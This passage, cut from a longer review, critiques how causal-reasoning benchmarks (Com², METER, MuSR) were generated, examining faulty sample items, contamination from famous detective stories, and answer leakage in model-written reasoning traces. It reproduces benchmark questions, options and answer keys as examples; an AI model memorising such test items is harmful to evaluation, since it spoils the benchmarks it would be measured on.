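| Counterfactual | Elmford closed its bridge in 2019, and two shops failed. What if the bridge had stayed open? | Both shops would have survived | The shops would have failed sooner |

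The direct and transition questions differ only in one wrong option, so if a transition question is harder, that option must be the reason.

### From the graph to the finished item

GPT-4o-mini receives the chains and returns the question, the options, the correct answer and a slow-thinking trace (a long first-person chain of reasoning) in one response. The model has to keep the question as concise as possible and leave out the middle events. In every question type except decision, the correct answer should be the last event of one particular chain.

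According to Xiong and colleagues, a transition question includes the last event of the faulty chain as a wrong option, and an intervention question includes the last event of the blocked chain. But neither prompt contains this instruction, and both require only that every option except the answer be wrong. If GPT-4o-mini leaves petrol rationing out of the options for the transition question about the bridge, it becomes a direct question.

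The account of interventions is also contradictory about how the chains end. If the last event of the blocked chain is a distractor and the last event of the other chain is the correct answer, the two events must be different. They are different in the paper's workflow diagram, which shows two chains that start from pressure, one ending in success and the other in breakdown, the correct answer. But the prompt that produces the chains requires both to have the same last event, and the answer format ends each of them with "SAME EVENT".

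In another version of the bridge example, both chains end in closed shops. In the common chain, the shops lose customers. In the less likely one, lorries can't reach the shops, the shelves empty, and customers give up. The ferry carries people but not lorries, so it blocks the first chain and leaves the second. The correct answer is that some shops close, with or without the ferry, so a model that ignored the intervention would still get the question right. If the chains had different endings, the same model would choose the closed shops and get it wrong.

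The version with one ending could still test whether a model assumes, as people sometimes do, that blocking one route to an outcome prevents the outcome. But it would need to be paired with a second version in which the ferry also carries lorries, so that the shops survive. A model would get credit only for answering both correctly.

### Checking the published samples

#### Sarah's symptoms

The sample direct question is what would eventually happen if Sarah had ignored her symptoms completely, and the correct answer is a sudden health crisis. The wording is counterfactual, since "had ignored" implies that she did not ignore them. Two of the wrong options, a follow-up appointment and a prescription for pain relief, seem to come from a chain in which Sarah went to a doctor. The question is also about a particular person, although direct chains are supposed to start from abstract events. The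 item may be labeled with the wrong type.

It would not be a good counterfactual item either. It doesn't mention what Sarah actually did or what her symptoms were. If she had a cold, she would probably have felt better after a short period, which is one of the wrong options. The instruction to be concise may have made the item somewhat worse, because it encourages the model to drop the details that make one outcome more likely than the others.

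For direct questions, the prompt should tell the model to state in the present tense that the first event happens, and to include enough detail to determine the answer. A corrected question could be: "A person ignores a toothache that has been getting worse for a month. What is most likely to have happened a year later?" The correct answer would be that a dentist had to remove the tooth, and one wrong option would be that it healed by itself.

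#### The bookshelf

The sample transition question asks for the first step in building a bookshelf from scratch, not for an effect. The correct answer is to gather materials and tools. People do that before they build anything, so it can't be the last event in a chain that begins with the building. The wrong options are to paint the finished bookshelf, attend a woodworking workshop and share the experience on social media. A reader can reject painting and sharing because they come too late, without thinking about scene drift or thresholds.

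The transition prompt makes this mistake easy because it doesn't tell GPT-4o-mini to ask for the most plausible outcome, as Xiong and colleagues' prompt for direct questions does. It should require a question about a long-term effect, with the last event of the faulty chain as a wrong option.

The item could then ask for the most likely long-term effect when someone builds a bookshelf and is pleased with it. The correct answer might be that they go on to build more of their own furniture. A distractor with a threshold effect would be that the local furniture shop goes out of business, since one lost bookshelf sale makes little difference to it. A distractor with scene drift would be that they get promoted at the office. In the chain behind it, people praise their work and praise for work leads to promotion, but the praise is for the bookshelf and the promotion depends on their office work.

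#### The snapped twig

In the sample intervention question, a child breaks a twig off a tree, and a nearby animal hears the noise and senses a threat. The reader has to choose what happens next, and the correct answer is that the animal hides in a burrow. Nothing in the question blocks an earlier cause, and a sudden noise ordinarily frightens an animal.

The options suggest how this happened. In one, a bird flies to a nearby tree, and in another, a bird returns to its nest with food. In a third, a predator gives up and leaves, so the animal can come out safely. GPT-4o-mini probably had one chain about a bird and another about an animal that is frightened, hides, and later emerges. If so, the supposed intervention is the second event of the animal's chain, which breaks the prompt's rule against middle events in the question. The correct answer is also a middle event, while the chain's real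 ending appears among the wrong options.

The paper includes another item of this kind in a comparison between two versions of a Llama model. Someone watches a meteor shower and decides to organize a gathering for the next one. The question is what will likely happen if they develop a sudden interest in astronomy instead. This is closer to an intervention, because "instead" replaces one event with another. The correct answer is that they enrol in an advanced astrophysics course. Doing a research project and publishing a paper count as wrong, although both look like later events in the same chain.

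The untrained Llama model chose deeper friendships, an option that seems to come from the original plan for a gathering. Its reasoning was that a casual interest seldom leads to advanced study and that people with a new hobby often look for others who share it. Deeper friendships seem a better prediction than the official answer for most people who enjoy a meteor shower.

Both items appear to come from chains with different endings, although the prompt required the same ending. GPT-4o-mini may have ignored that instruction. The prompt already told the model to interrupt the first chain, so repeating this might not have helped with the twig. It would be better to make the model state separately which link the new event blocks, so that a person could see at once when it blocks none.

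A corrected item could keep the snapping twig: "A child snaps a twig near a feeding rabbit. Someone has just blocked the entrance to its burrow. What does the rabbit most likely do?" The usual outcome, hiding in the burrow, becomes the distractor, and the correct answer is that the rabbit runs for the nearest hedge.

#### The floating coin

The sample counterfactual question is what will happen next if a coin floats away in zero gravity, and the correct answer is that it collides with an experimental device. Xiong and colleagues define a counterfactual in terms of a past event that could have gone differently, but this question includes no past event. It calls for an ordinary prediction about an unusual place, since a real coin could float away from an astronaut.

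The problem comes partly from the prompt for the chains, which describes a counterfactual scenario as "science fiction or an event which is unable to intervene". Zero gravity fits the "science fiction" part well enough. The question also leaves out the setting, so a reader has to either guess that the coin is in some kind of laboratory or reject the other three options because they involve falling, landing or rolling.

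The prompt should instead require the question to describe what happened, change one past event and keep everything else the same. Ideally, the answer would also depend on something that only the real outcome reveals. For example, the question could be, "Maya dropped a coin in her kitchen, and it rolled under the fridge. If a rolled-up towel had been lying along the bottom of the fridge, where would the coin have ended up?" The correct answer is against the towel. A reader can work this out only because the coin's rolling under the fridge shows which way it was heading.

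#### The balloon ride

Only the decision sample matches its type. It asks how to prevent disaster on a hot air balloon ride. The correct answers are equipment checks, pilots trained for extreme conditions, and no-fly zones in busy airspace. But the wrong options include ignoring weather warnings and letting the passengers control the balloon, so a reader can get full marks by choosing whatever sounds responsible.

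Better distractors would be sensible actions that don't prevent an accident, such as insuring the balloon or filming the flight. But they have to be clearly different from the correct answers. In another decision item, about civil unrest after abrupt changes in energy policy, one of the correct answers is to assess energy needs regularly, which prevents nothing unless someone acts on the assessment.

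### How common the faults might be

These examples suggest that faults are not rare among the 2,500 items. If one item in five were faulty and Xiong and colleagues had picked their five examples at random, the chance of at least four being faulty would be less than 1%. But they may not have picked at random, and five items are too few to estimate how many of the 2,500 have similar faults. Xiong and colleagues released the data on GitHub, so reading a random sample would give an estimate. With 100 items of each type, the estimated share of faulty items in each type would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

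In the human evaluation of Com², annotators who had the causal graphs chose the correct answer for 92% of the Com²-main items they saw. This doesn't resolve the issue, because a person can answer the bookshelf question correctly without noticing that it isn't a transition question.

A script could find some of the faults. The prompts require each chain in a fixed format, so if a builder stores the chains with the items, the script can check whether the correct answer matches the last event of the right chain, whether the question includes a middle event, and whether the required distractor is present. The wording will vary, so the script would need to measure similarity in meaning. A second language model could also classify each question by type without being given its label, and it would probably classify Sarah's question as counterfactual.

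In most of the faulty samples, the official answer is still the best option, so a model with more knowledge will usually score higher overall. The faults affect comparisons between question types more. If many transition questions resemble the one about the bookshelf, a model's score on them depends partly on its knowledge of carpentry, so a low score might not mean that it is unable to spot a broken chain.

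## Building questions from existing stories and passages

A builder can start from an existing text, whereas Com²-main has a model invent everything. A detective story already contains a crime, suspects and a solution, and an encyclopaedia article may state why something happened. The drawback is contamination, because a model's training data may include an item or the story behind it, so the model can answer from memory.

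### Detective stories in Com²-hard

Com²-hard takes its stories from the Birth of the Modern Detective Story (BMDS) collection, which covers 1890 to 1920. Hammond and Stern built the collection to study how the genre developed (*Out of the Slaughterhouse*, 2022). Students read each story in pairs and answered 61 questions about its crimes, culprits and clues.

In the annotation guidelines, a clue is legible if readers can recognize it as a clue, and usable if it also points an alert reader towards the right solution. Hammond and Stern found that writers of the period increasingly relied on clues, but not necessarily on usable ones. A detective story can therefore be good even if readers have no way to solve it.

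Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each story, name the criminal or criminals, and list the facts and people's actions without the detective's inferences. The model then wrote 418 decision items, 418 counterfactual items and 418 intervention items. Decision items ask how someone could have prevented the crime. Intervention items ask who is guilty. For these, the model left the story's key clue, which the students had recorded, out of the list of facts. Xiong and colleagues write that the clue then serves as an intervention "added to the question".

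This again departs from Pearl's definition of an intervention, because finding footprints in the snow changes nothing about a theft. An example that fits his definition is locking the window beforehand.

The published prompts don't put the clue back into the question either. One prompt asks for a puzzle without the clue. The next asks for a slow-thinking trace in which the reasoner accuses an innocent person, becomes aware of the clue and corrects the mistake. The clue therefore appears in the trace, which a model taking the test normally doesn't see.

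#### The Beryl Coronet

The sample intervention item comes from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Adventure of the Beryl Coronet". A banker, Alexander Holder, wakes at night and finds his son Arthur holding a damaged coronet with three gems missing. Sherlock Holmes works out that Holder's niece Mary passed the coronet through a window to her lover, Sir George Burnwell. Arthur saw her, ran out barefoot, wrestled most of the coronet back from Burnwell and kept quiet to protect her. Holmes infers the struggle from the booted and barefoot tracks in the snow. He then buys Burnwell's old shoes and finds they fit the booted tracks.

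The item's seven facts do not include the tracks or the shoes. Arthur was holding the coronet and had asked his father for money. Mary was at a side window just before the theft and later left a note saying she would not return. A maid, Lucy Parr, had slipped out and come back. Burnwell often visited and had a questionable reputation. The options are these four people and "None of the above", and the correct answer is Burnwell.

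Nothing here puts Burnwell at the house that night. Someone who didn't know the story would have more reason to choose Arthur, whose father caught him with the coronet, or Mary, who was at the window and then fled. Mary is guilty in the story, but choosing her is scored as wrong. The surest way to answer correctly is to remember Conan Doyle's story.

The item needs the shoes as well as the restored footprints, because the footprints alone show only that some man in boots was outside. It should ask who carried the coronet away from the house. The builder could also keep a second version without this evidence and add the option "The facts do not show who did it", which would be the correct answer in that version. A model that chose Burnwell in both versions would probably be relying on memory.

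#### Silver Blaze

In "Silver Blaze", a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead on the moor with a shattered skull. The police arrest Fitzroy Simpson, a bookmaker who had been asking questions at the stables, but Holmes clears him. Straker had drugged the stable boy and led the horse out to lame it with a small surgical knife, because he expected to make money if it lost. The frightened horse killed him with a kick to the head.

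The sample counterfactual item asks who is most likely responsible for Straker's death and the horse's disappearance. The question isn't counterfactual, because it changes nothing about the past. The answer marked correct is Simpson, and the horse isn't among the options.

The item also includes good evidence against its own answer. Its crime summary mentions signs that Straker was plotting to harm the horse. Its list of facts includes the surgical knife and the dog that did not bark. The dog's silence suggests that it knew the intruder, but Simpson was a stranger. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark that asks models to name the culprits in mystery stories, uses the same story and names Straker as the culprit. A model that remembers "Silver Blaze" would probably choose Straker, and Com² would mark it wrong.

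The prompts may explain this. For an intervention item, the prompt that produces the trace fixes the answer in advance. For a counterfactual item, GPT-4o-mini writes the question, options, trace and answer together, and the prompt doesn't require the answer to agree with the story.

Conan Doyle's story already contains a better question. Holmes points out that powdered opium has a noticeable taste, which the stable boy's curry disguised. An item could ask what would probably have happened if the boy's supper had been plain mutton. The boy would have tasted the drug and stopped eating, so he would have been awake when Straker came for the horse.

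#### The Noble Bachelor

In the sample decision item, a bride named Hatty Doran leaves her wedding breakfast and goes off with Francis Moulton. The item describes Moulton as her former fiancé and asks how someone could have prevented her disappearance. In Conan Doyle's story, he is the husband she had believed dead, so the wedding that day was not valid and leaving was no crime. One of the correct answers is to do background checks on the wedding guests, but these would have missed Moulton, who was in the church as a member of the public.

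### What models remember of famous stories

In Com²-main, most models did worse on intervention items than on decision items, but in Com²-hard most did better on intervention items. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the stories. This reversal is only weak evidence of memorization, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

Gupta tested the idea more directly by changing characters' names. The stories are out of copyright, so Gupta expects models to have trained on the texts and on commentary about them. Accuracy was highest with the original names and dropped noticeably when Gupta swapped the names of all the characters. The drop was smaller when the new names came from Harry Potter or belonged to film stars.

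Models may remember the original stories, which could explain this pattern. A remembered name leads to a wrong answer if it now belongs to another character, but is easier to discard if it no longer appears in the text. However, swapping names could also make a story harder to follow, which is how Gupta interprets the drop. Even with new names, a model could recognize a story from plot details such as a missing racehorse and a silent dog.

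The same experiments suggest that some of the culprits in Com²-hard's answer keys are wrong. GPT-4o-mini, which extracted the culprits for Com², named the right one only 74.1% of the time in Gupta's tests, and it did much worse on long texts. That average includes the stories with altered names, so the model's error rate on the originals was probably lower. The BMDS annotations can't easily be used to correct the answer keys because they record the number of culprits but not their names.

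*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) offers a way to describe the flaw in the coronet item. It compares imaginary readers who each assign a probability to every suspect. A "brilliant" reader uses the clues in the text as well as possible. A "know-it-all" reader also knows how such stories are generated. The clues are sufficient if the brilliant reader makes nearly as much progress towards the culprit as the know-it-all. A generator that always told the same story would fail this test, because anyone who had seen an earlier copy would know the culprit without the clues. A model that has memorized "The Beryl Coronet" can likewise identify the culprit without using the clues.

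Wagner and colleagues measure how uninformed a reader M is by the cross-entropy

H = −Σ p\*(y) log p(y),

where p\*(y) is the probability that the know-it-all gives suspect y and p(y) is the probability that M gives the same suspect. Suppose the know-it-all is certain that Burnwell did it. A reader who hasn't seen the facts gives each of the four suspects a probability of 0.25, so H = −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If the seven facts lower the reader's probability for Burnwell to 0.10, H rises to 3.3 bits. The reader would have been better informed without the facts. Mysteries often mislead a careless reader in this way halfway through, but a fair one also contains clues that a careful reader can use to recover.

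By these measures, Agatha Christie's stories are fairer than Conan Doyle's. Com²-hard could still have chosen the fairer stories from its own source. The documentation for *The Birth of the Modern Detective Story (BMDS) Dataset* lists columns for whether the clues are sufficient to solve the case, whether a culprit first appears in the reveal, whether the annotators guessed correctly, and which sentence begins the reveal. A benchmark builder could keep only solvable stories, cut each one at that sentence, and include the essential clue in the question. Xiong and colleagues do not describe selecting stories this way.

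The collection also offers a simple test for contamination. Hammond and Stern set out to collect every English detective story of the period, including work by Conan Doyle's forgotten competitors. Far fewer people have written about the competitors' stories, so models should remember them less well. If a model names many more culprits correctly in Holmes stories than in obscure ones of similar difficulty, it is probably relying on memory.

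### Annotated passages in METER

Li and colleagues built METER from short factual passages in four existing datasets, mostly of news and Wikipedia text. People had already marked a cause and an effect in each passage. Because every passage has a question at each of the three levels, a difference in scores between levels can't come from a difference in passages.

Three of the datasets mark each event with a single trigger word. In a report of a plane crash, for example, the cause is "impact" and the effect is "destroyed". These words don't give enough detail for a clear question, so Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each trigger into a short description of the event, with instructions not to add causes, effects or background.

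Li and colleagues then tried to remove pairs that a model could link from memory. They showed each pair, without its passage, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model, and asked whether the two events were causally related. They kept a pair only if all three models answered no. An automatic filter removed very short descriptions, and three people checked the remaining pairs, discarding any pair that at least one of them rejected. These steps removed over 90% of the pool and left 6,372 pairs.

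#### Writing the questions and options

At the lowest level, each question is a template such as "What leads to {EVENT}?" filled with the effect, and the correct answer is the annotated cause. About half the questions ask for the effect instead. For the two higher levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro invents a new action or changes a detail of the past event, such as its timing or participants, and then writes the correct answer. Answers at these levels therefore start as a language model's predictions, as in Com², rather than as annotations from the passage, although people revise them.

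Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes four wrong options, one of each type in the table. It must explain why each is wrong but tempting, and the options must match the correct answer in style and length. The examples come from a sample question about why Aimery of Cyprus adopted the title of king around April or May 1196. Li and colleagues don't label the options by type, but the types are fairly clear.

| Distractor type | What makes it wrong | Example |
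|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statement | It conflicts with the passage or the question | The Pope refused to address Aimery as king |
| Unfounded statement | Nothing in the passage supports it | Aimery had married a Byzantine princess |
| Causal reversal | It swaps the cause and the effect | Aimery's new title led the Pope to call him king |
| Irrelevant fact | It is in the passage but has no causal link to the question | Catholic prelates took the Greek bishops' property |

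This design makes wrong answers informative because each type corresponds to a different mistake. It works only if the answer marked correct is right and each distractor is wrong for the intended reason.

Student annotators edited every item, and another group voted on whether to keep it. They had to reject items whose question did not fit its level or whose answer did not follow from the passage. About 65% of the pairs became finished entries, and agreement between the annotators was substantial.

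#### What the memory filter leaves behind

The filter removes pairs such as an impact and the destruction of an aircraft, because any model can link them. It is more likely to keep pairs such as a permit problem and Godflesh missing a concert. Most remaining items are about particular events whose connection a reader has to find in the passage. This suits Li and colleagues' aim of testing contextual reasoning, but it leaves METER with few of the familiar causal links that a commonsense benchmark needs.

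The filter also tends to keep annotation errors. If someone has wrongly marked two events as cause and effect, the models will usually answer that there is no link, and the pair passes. As a hypothetical example, if 500 of 10,000 annotated pairs are wrong, and all three models answer no for 90% of the wrong pairs but only 5% of the correct ones, the filter would keep 450 wrong pairs and 475 correct ones. This would raise the error rate from 5% to 49%. Human checks came after the filter, but the stricter the filter, the larger the share of errors they have to catch.

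The question about Aimery seems to contain an uncaught error. The answer marked correct is that the Pope styled Aimery king in a letter in December 1196, but a letter in December can't have caused an event in the spring. The passage says that Aimery may have taken the title around that time "because" the Pope was already using it by December. Here "because" introduces a historian's evidence for the date. The supposed causal reversal, in which Aimery's title led to the Pope's wording, is in the right direction. Three models that saw these two events without the passage would have had good reason to answer no.

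The other questions on this passage have problems too. The intervention question is what will happen if the Pope makes the Catholic prelates share their new income with the Greek bishops. According to the answer key, the prelates will use the payments to pressure the bishops into accepting their authority. They might, but nothing in the passage suggests it. The more obvious effect, that the Greek bishops get some of their money back, isn't among the answer choices.

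The counterfactual question is what would have happened if the Pope had called Aimery only "Lord of Cyprus". The correct answer is that Aimery would have had to make greater concessions to the new archdiocese. One distractor is that he would have sought a royal title from Emperor Henry VI. This is attractive to anyone who knows the history, because the real Aimery did seek his crown from Henry, whose envoys appear at the start of the passage.

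One passage isn't enough to estimate the benchmark's error rate, but Li and colleagues chose this one as an example, and it had passed every human check. To improve the lowest level, annotators could also check whether the cause in each pair happened first and whether the effect would probably have been different without it, since the letter fails both tests.

### Mysteries written to a plan

Benchmark builders can keep the form of a detective story but avoid famous plots by having a model write new stories. Stories written without a plan tend to be poor. Wagner and colleagues found that even strong models have difficulty writing mysteries that are both surprising and fair. To avoid this, *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) fixed the solution and the clues before GPT-4 wrote any of the story.

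MuSR has 756 items, of which 250 are murder mysteries. Each mystery has two suspects, and a program picks one at random as the murderer. The murderer gets a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of these and a suspicious detail that proves nothing, such as belonging to a gang. The correct answer is the suspect with all three, so it is set before the story is written.

GPT-4 then expands each of these facts into a reasoning tree. It supports a conclusion with two facts for the story and one piece of common sense that the story will leave out. A simple branch might look like this:

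- Conclusion: Rosa could get into the locked study.
  - Story fact: Rosa cleans every room in the house on Fridays.
  - Story fact: The owner is always out on Fridays.
  - Common sense, unstated: someone who cleans a locked room while the owner is out usually has a key.

GPT-4 can expand the story facts again in the same way, though Sprague and colleagues found that trees with only one or two levels worked best. Simple checks reject branches that reveal too much, for example by using the word "motive" in a lower-level fact. If three attempts fail, the program stops expanding that branch.

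Finally, GPT-4 turns the story facts into prose, writing a separate chapter for each suspect because a model that receives all the facts at once tends to summarize and drop some of them. In a trial with 25 mysteries, the stories contained 67% of the planned facts without chapters or checks and 95% with both. GPT-4 solved 84% of the complete versions, compared with 60% when Sprague and colleagues left out the checks. The higher score was a good sign because missing or contradictory clues may make a mystery unsolvable.

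In one published example, someone kills Mack with a nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. Ana had travelled there with him and resented his mockery of her faith, but nothing connects her to the weapon. Mackenzie was also at the site, was jealous that Mack had become team captain, and owned a matching nunchaku. Under the rule, the killer is therefore Mackenzie.

The prose is less reliable than the plan. In one story, security cameras showed Mackenzie buying a nunchaku a week before the murder, yet the detective finds it under a layer of dust and concludes that Mackenzie has outgrown it. A careful reader might take the dust as evidence that he hadn't used it. Such slips seem to ruin few of the mysteries. Three people answered each of 34 mysteries, and the majority matched the answer key 94% of the time.

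Those readers' instructions included the rule about means, motive and opportunity. The rule makes the answer clear, but it is a convention of the puzzle. A real detective might decide that one suspect's motive was much stronger. GPT-4 solved 65.6% of the mysteries when Sprague and colleagues told it only to think step by step, and 80.4% when they also explained the rule.

The method also depends on a capable model to generate the trees. GPT-3.5 produced a tree in which two women were alone in the kitchen because one had life insurance and the other was a police officer. The automatic checks accepted it because they mainly screen for forbidden words. A person or a second model would have to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

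Solving MuSR's mysteries requires inferring from evidence who did something, not predicting the effect of an intervention. The benchmark's 256 stories about people moving objects would be easier to adapt. The question in these is where someone will look for an object. In one example, a barista is busy decorating a coffee and doesn't see the manager move something from the fridge to the storage room. The program records who saw each move and assumes that people look where they last saw the object, so it could also compute a definite answer to the counterfactual question of where the barista would have looked if she had been watching.

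### Contamination, control and cost

| | Com²-hard | METER | MuSR mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Published detective stories | News and encyclopaedia passages | New stories by GPT-4 |
| Source of the answer | GPT-4o-mini's reading of the story | Annotated pair at the lowest level; edited model predictions above it | A program, before the story exists |
| Main contamination risk | Models know the plots | Models know the passages or their subjects | Models have trained on the published items |
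| Main cost | Model calls to read and summarize whole stories | Screening a large pool and paying annotators | Many model calls for each story |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't guarantee that METER is free of contamination. The filter tests whether models can link two events, not whether the passage was in their training data. It also runs before Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the intervention and counterfactual questions, so it can't show whether a model could answer those without the passage. Giving the same three models the finished questions without the passage would test this.

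MuSR offers the best protection against models having trained on the test stories, but only if someone keeps using its generator to produce new ones. The original stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. A laboratory could generate a new set before each round of testing and keep it private until the round is over.

Replacing the other two benchmarks would take more work. The supply of detective stories from 1890 to 1920 is fixed, and new METER items would need freshly annotated passages. METER's filters are also designed to discard most candidate pairs. If the 6,372 pairs were less than a tenth of the pool, Li and colleagues must have started with more than 63,000. A MuSR mystery has about ten reasoning steps and two chapters, so generating one might take a dozen successful calls to GPT-4, plus retries. That is a lot of calls for one question, but the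 same plan could support several questions.

A new benchmark of causal reasoning in stories should therefore start from a planned solution, and adding human editing like METER's would be useful. Editors who have the plan can check each link and compare it with the prose. They could catch an inconsistency, such as a dusty nunchaku that is only a week old, and correct that sentence without affecting the answer.

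## Writing and checking the slow-thinking traces

Each Com² item comes with a slow-thinking trace. The trace can show readers why an answer is correct, be added to a model's prompt to help it answer the question, or be used to train a model that will later answer new questions without one.

A trace that suits one of these uses may not suit another. An explanation of why shops near a closed bridge go out of business has to include the fact that they go out of business. If the same text goes into a prompt, the model can copy the answer. If it goes into training data, a model may learn to start from the answer, which it won't have for a new question.

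### How GPT-4o-mini writes a trace

The Com² prompts list eight actions, and GPT-4o-mini builds each trace from a selection of them.

| Action | What GPT-4o-mini should do |
|---|---|
| Systematic analysis | Work out what the question gives, what it asks for and what limits the answer |
| Method reuse | Recognize a familiar type of problem and apply the usual solution |
| Comparison | Compare the options in detail |
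| Divide | Split the problem into smaller ones |
| Conquer | Solve the smaller problems in turn, guided by the causal chain |
| Self-refinement | Look for errors in the reasoning so far and correct them |
| Context identification | Summarize the relevant background |
| Emphasizing constraints | Repeat any restrictions on the answer |

Most of these actions come from *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a study of an early model that reasons at length before it answers. Wu, Peng and colleagues named six patterns in o1's reasoning and counted them in 20 to 30 samples from each of four benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues split one pattern, divide and conquer, into two actions and added comparison.

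The definitions still reflect their origin in mathematics and programming. Systematic analysis, for example, is supposed to end with a choice of algorithm and data structures, which doesn't help with a question about Sarah's symptoms. Wu and colleagues included two benchmarks they class as commonsense reasoning, but one requires combining several documents and the other requires writing text that meets strict constraints. On the writing benchmark, o1-preview scored 34.1%, below the 43.4% scored by the ordinary model GPT-4o. The study is therefore weak evidence that these actions help predict everyday effects.

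For direct, transition and counterfactual questions, the prompts also tell GPT-4o-mini to make a mistake and then correct it, starting the correction with "wait". In a transition question, the mistake should come from following the faulty chain, such as the one from a swim in the sea to dehydration. Such a trace could be useful because it would show where the chain breaks. But the prompt mistakenly tells GPT-4o-mini to correct itself by reasoning along the same faulty chain instead of the sound one.

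### What a printed trace looks like

GPT-4o-mini already has the causal chain, and therefore the answer, when it starts writing the trace, so the trace justifies that answer rather than recording how anyone found it.

The trace for Sarah's question has seven steps. In the first, GPT-4o-mini writes that ignoring health problems usually makes them worse, which already points to the answer. It rejects the option that she feels better in the third step and settles on a sudden health crisis in the fifth. The sixth step is written as a correction, "Wait, I almost concluded that she might just feel better", but the earlier steps had not reached any such conclusion.

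The trace for the floating coin has the same fault. GPT-4o-mini rejects the option that the coin lands on a table, chooses the collision, and only then retracts the table option, as if it had accepted it earlier. The model included a correction, as instructed, but had made no error to correct.

GPT-4o-mini also adds facts in Sarah's trace, calling her symptoms "persistent" and "serious" when the question mentions only symptoms. Persistent, serious symptoms would make a crisis a reasonable prediction, so the additions hide the item's main weakness, which is that Sarah might have had a cold.

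### Giving traces to a model

Xiong and colleagues gave the traces to two small open models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and asked them to choose an answer. Both models scored much higher on Com²-main and Com²-hard than they had without the traces. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the traces making the causal relationships among events clearer.

The printed traces also contain the answers. The bookshelf trace ends with "the correct answer is B", and the balloon ride trace lists A, C and E as the valid choices. A model could score well by finding those letters in the text.

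Earlier research on explanations shows how large this effect can be. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied two collections of explanations that crowd workers had written for commonsense questions, CoS-E and ECQA. People who saw the options and an explanation, but not the question, picked the correct answer 43% of the time with CoS-E and 78% with ECQA.

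They also sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by content and gave them to two versions of T5, an older language model. One version had been trained without explanations, and the other with explanations for 5% of its training questions.

| The explanation contains | Number | Accuracy without training on explanations (%) | Accuracy with training on explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 547 | 46.8 | 89.0 |
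| Background knowledge only | 59 | 40.7 | 59.9 |
| Both | 82 | 46.3 | 87.4 |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0 | 54.7 |

Explanations that only gave away the answer raised accuracy by 42 points, compared with 19 points for those that only supplied knowledge. Some of each gain makes up for a loss, because adding explanations lowered the overall accuracy of the version with no prior exposure to them from 57.0% to 46.1%. The 19-point figure is also rough, since only 59 explanations were of the knowledge-only kind.

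Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a way to adjust for such leaks. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, but the same calculation works for traces and correct answers. First, find out which traces let a model choose the correct answer without seeing the question. Then calculate the gain, meaning accuracy with the trace minus accuracy without it, separately for the traces that leak and those that don't. The adjusted score is

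½ (gain with leaking traces + gain with non-leaking traces).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 traces leak. The leaking traces raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, and the other 100 raise it from 60% to 64%. The overall gain is 36.4 points, and the adjusted score, which is the average of the two groups' gains, is 22. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear how taking an average solves the problem. The objection is right here, because 20 of the 22 points come from leaks. It would be better to report the 4-point gain from the non-leaking traces separately.

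Three further controls would help to show what the models in the Com² experiment were doing.

| What the model receives | If it follows the reasoning | If it copies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A trace that stops before the conclusion | Much of the gain remains | The gain mostly disappears |
| The full trace with its steps shuffled | The gain shrinks | The gain hardly changes |
| An equally confident trace for a wrong option | It often rejects the trace | It usually chooses the wrong option |

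*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses the first control. It cuts one model's traces off at various points and gives them to a second model, which must either answer at once or continue reasoning. When the second model had to answer at once, its success on competition mathematics depended largely on whether the trace already contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the second model's own ability mattered more. When it could continue reasoning, partial traces helped on all the benchmarks. A builder should run both versions, since a partial trace may be a useful start even if it doesn't determine the answer.

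Removing the last sentence of a Com² trace would not be enough to hide the answer. In Sarah's trace, the first step contains a hint about the answer, and the third rules out the other three options.

Shuffling sentences can detect clues in their order. ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first, and Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on a few of them scored 93.9% with the original order but 76.7% with the sentences shuffled. A small effect would be harder to interpret for Com², because many steps in its printed traces don't depend on earlier ones, so shuffling might make little difference even to a model that uses their content.

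A trace that argues for a wrong option would be the most informative control. If a model chose the correct answer 95% of the time with the original traces, and the wrong option 85% of the time with traces that argue for it, it would mostly be following the traces.

### Training on traces

Xiong and colleagues also built a training set with the Com²-main procedure and trained the same two models on it. They report 8,386 examples, but the counts for the five types add up to 8,368. Half are direct questions, a third are intervention questions, and the other three types have about 475 each.

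Both models improved significantly on Com²-main but much less on Com²-hard. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can learn complex commonsense reasoning on simpler tasks and transfer it to harder ones. The models could also have improved by learning which options GPT-4o-mini tends to mark as correct, since it wrote the training questions and the Com²-main test questions from the same prompts. This would help less with the detective stories in Com²-hard, which used different prompts.

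The gains by question type don't settle the question. On Com²-hard, the models improved most on decision questions, probably because, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, they had not known how to handle questions with several correct answers, which is mainly a matter of format. On Com²-main, they improved least on transition questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples, but decision and counterfactual questions were just as rare and improved more. The slip in the transition prompt may have contributed.

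One answer from the trained LLaMA model suggests that it picked up GPT-4o-mini's habits. Its reasoning about the meteor shower refers twice to "the first causal chain", but the question contains no causal chain. GPT-4o-mini uses the same phrase in its trace for the snapped twig, where its prompt did contain two chains. The trained model then concludes that a research project and an astrophysics course both follow directly from an interest in astronomy, and it chooses the course, which is the official answer, without giving a reason to prefer it.

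Two more training runs would help to separate reasoning from habit. One would use the same questions and answers without the traces. If the model improved just as much, the traces would have added nothing. The other would use questions and traces from a different generator. The builder could also test every trained model on human-written questions, such as those in e-CARE.

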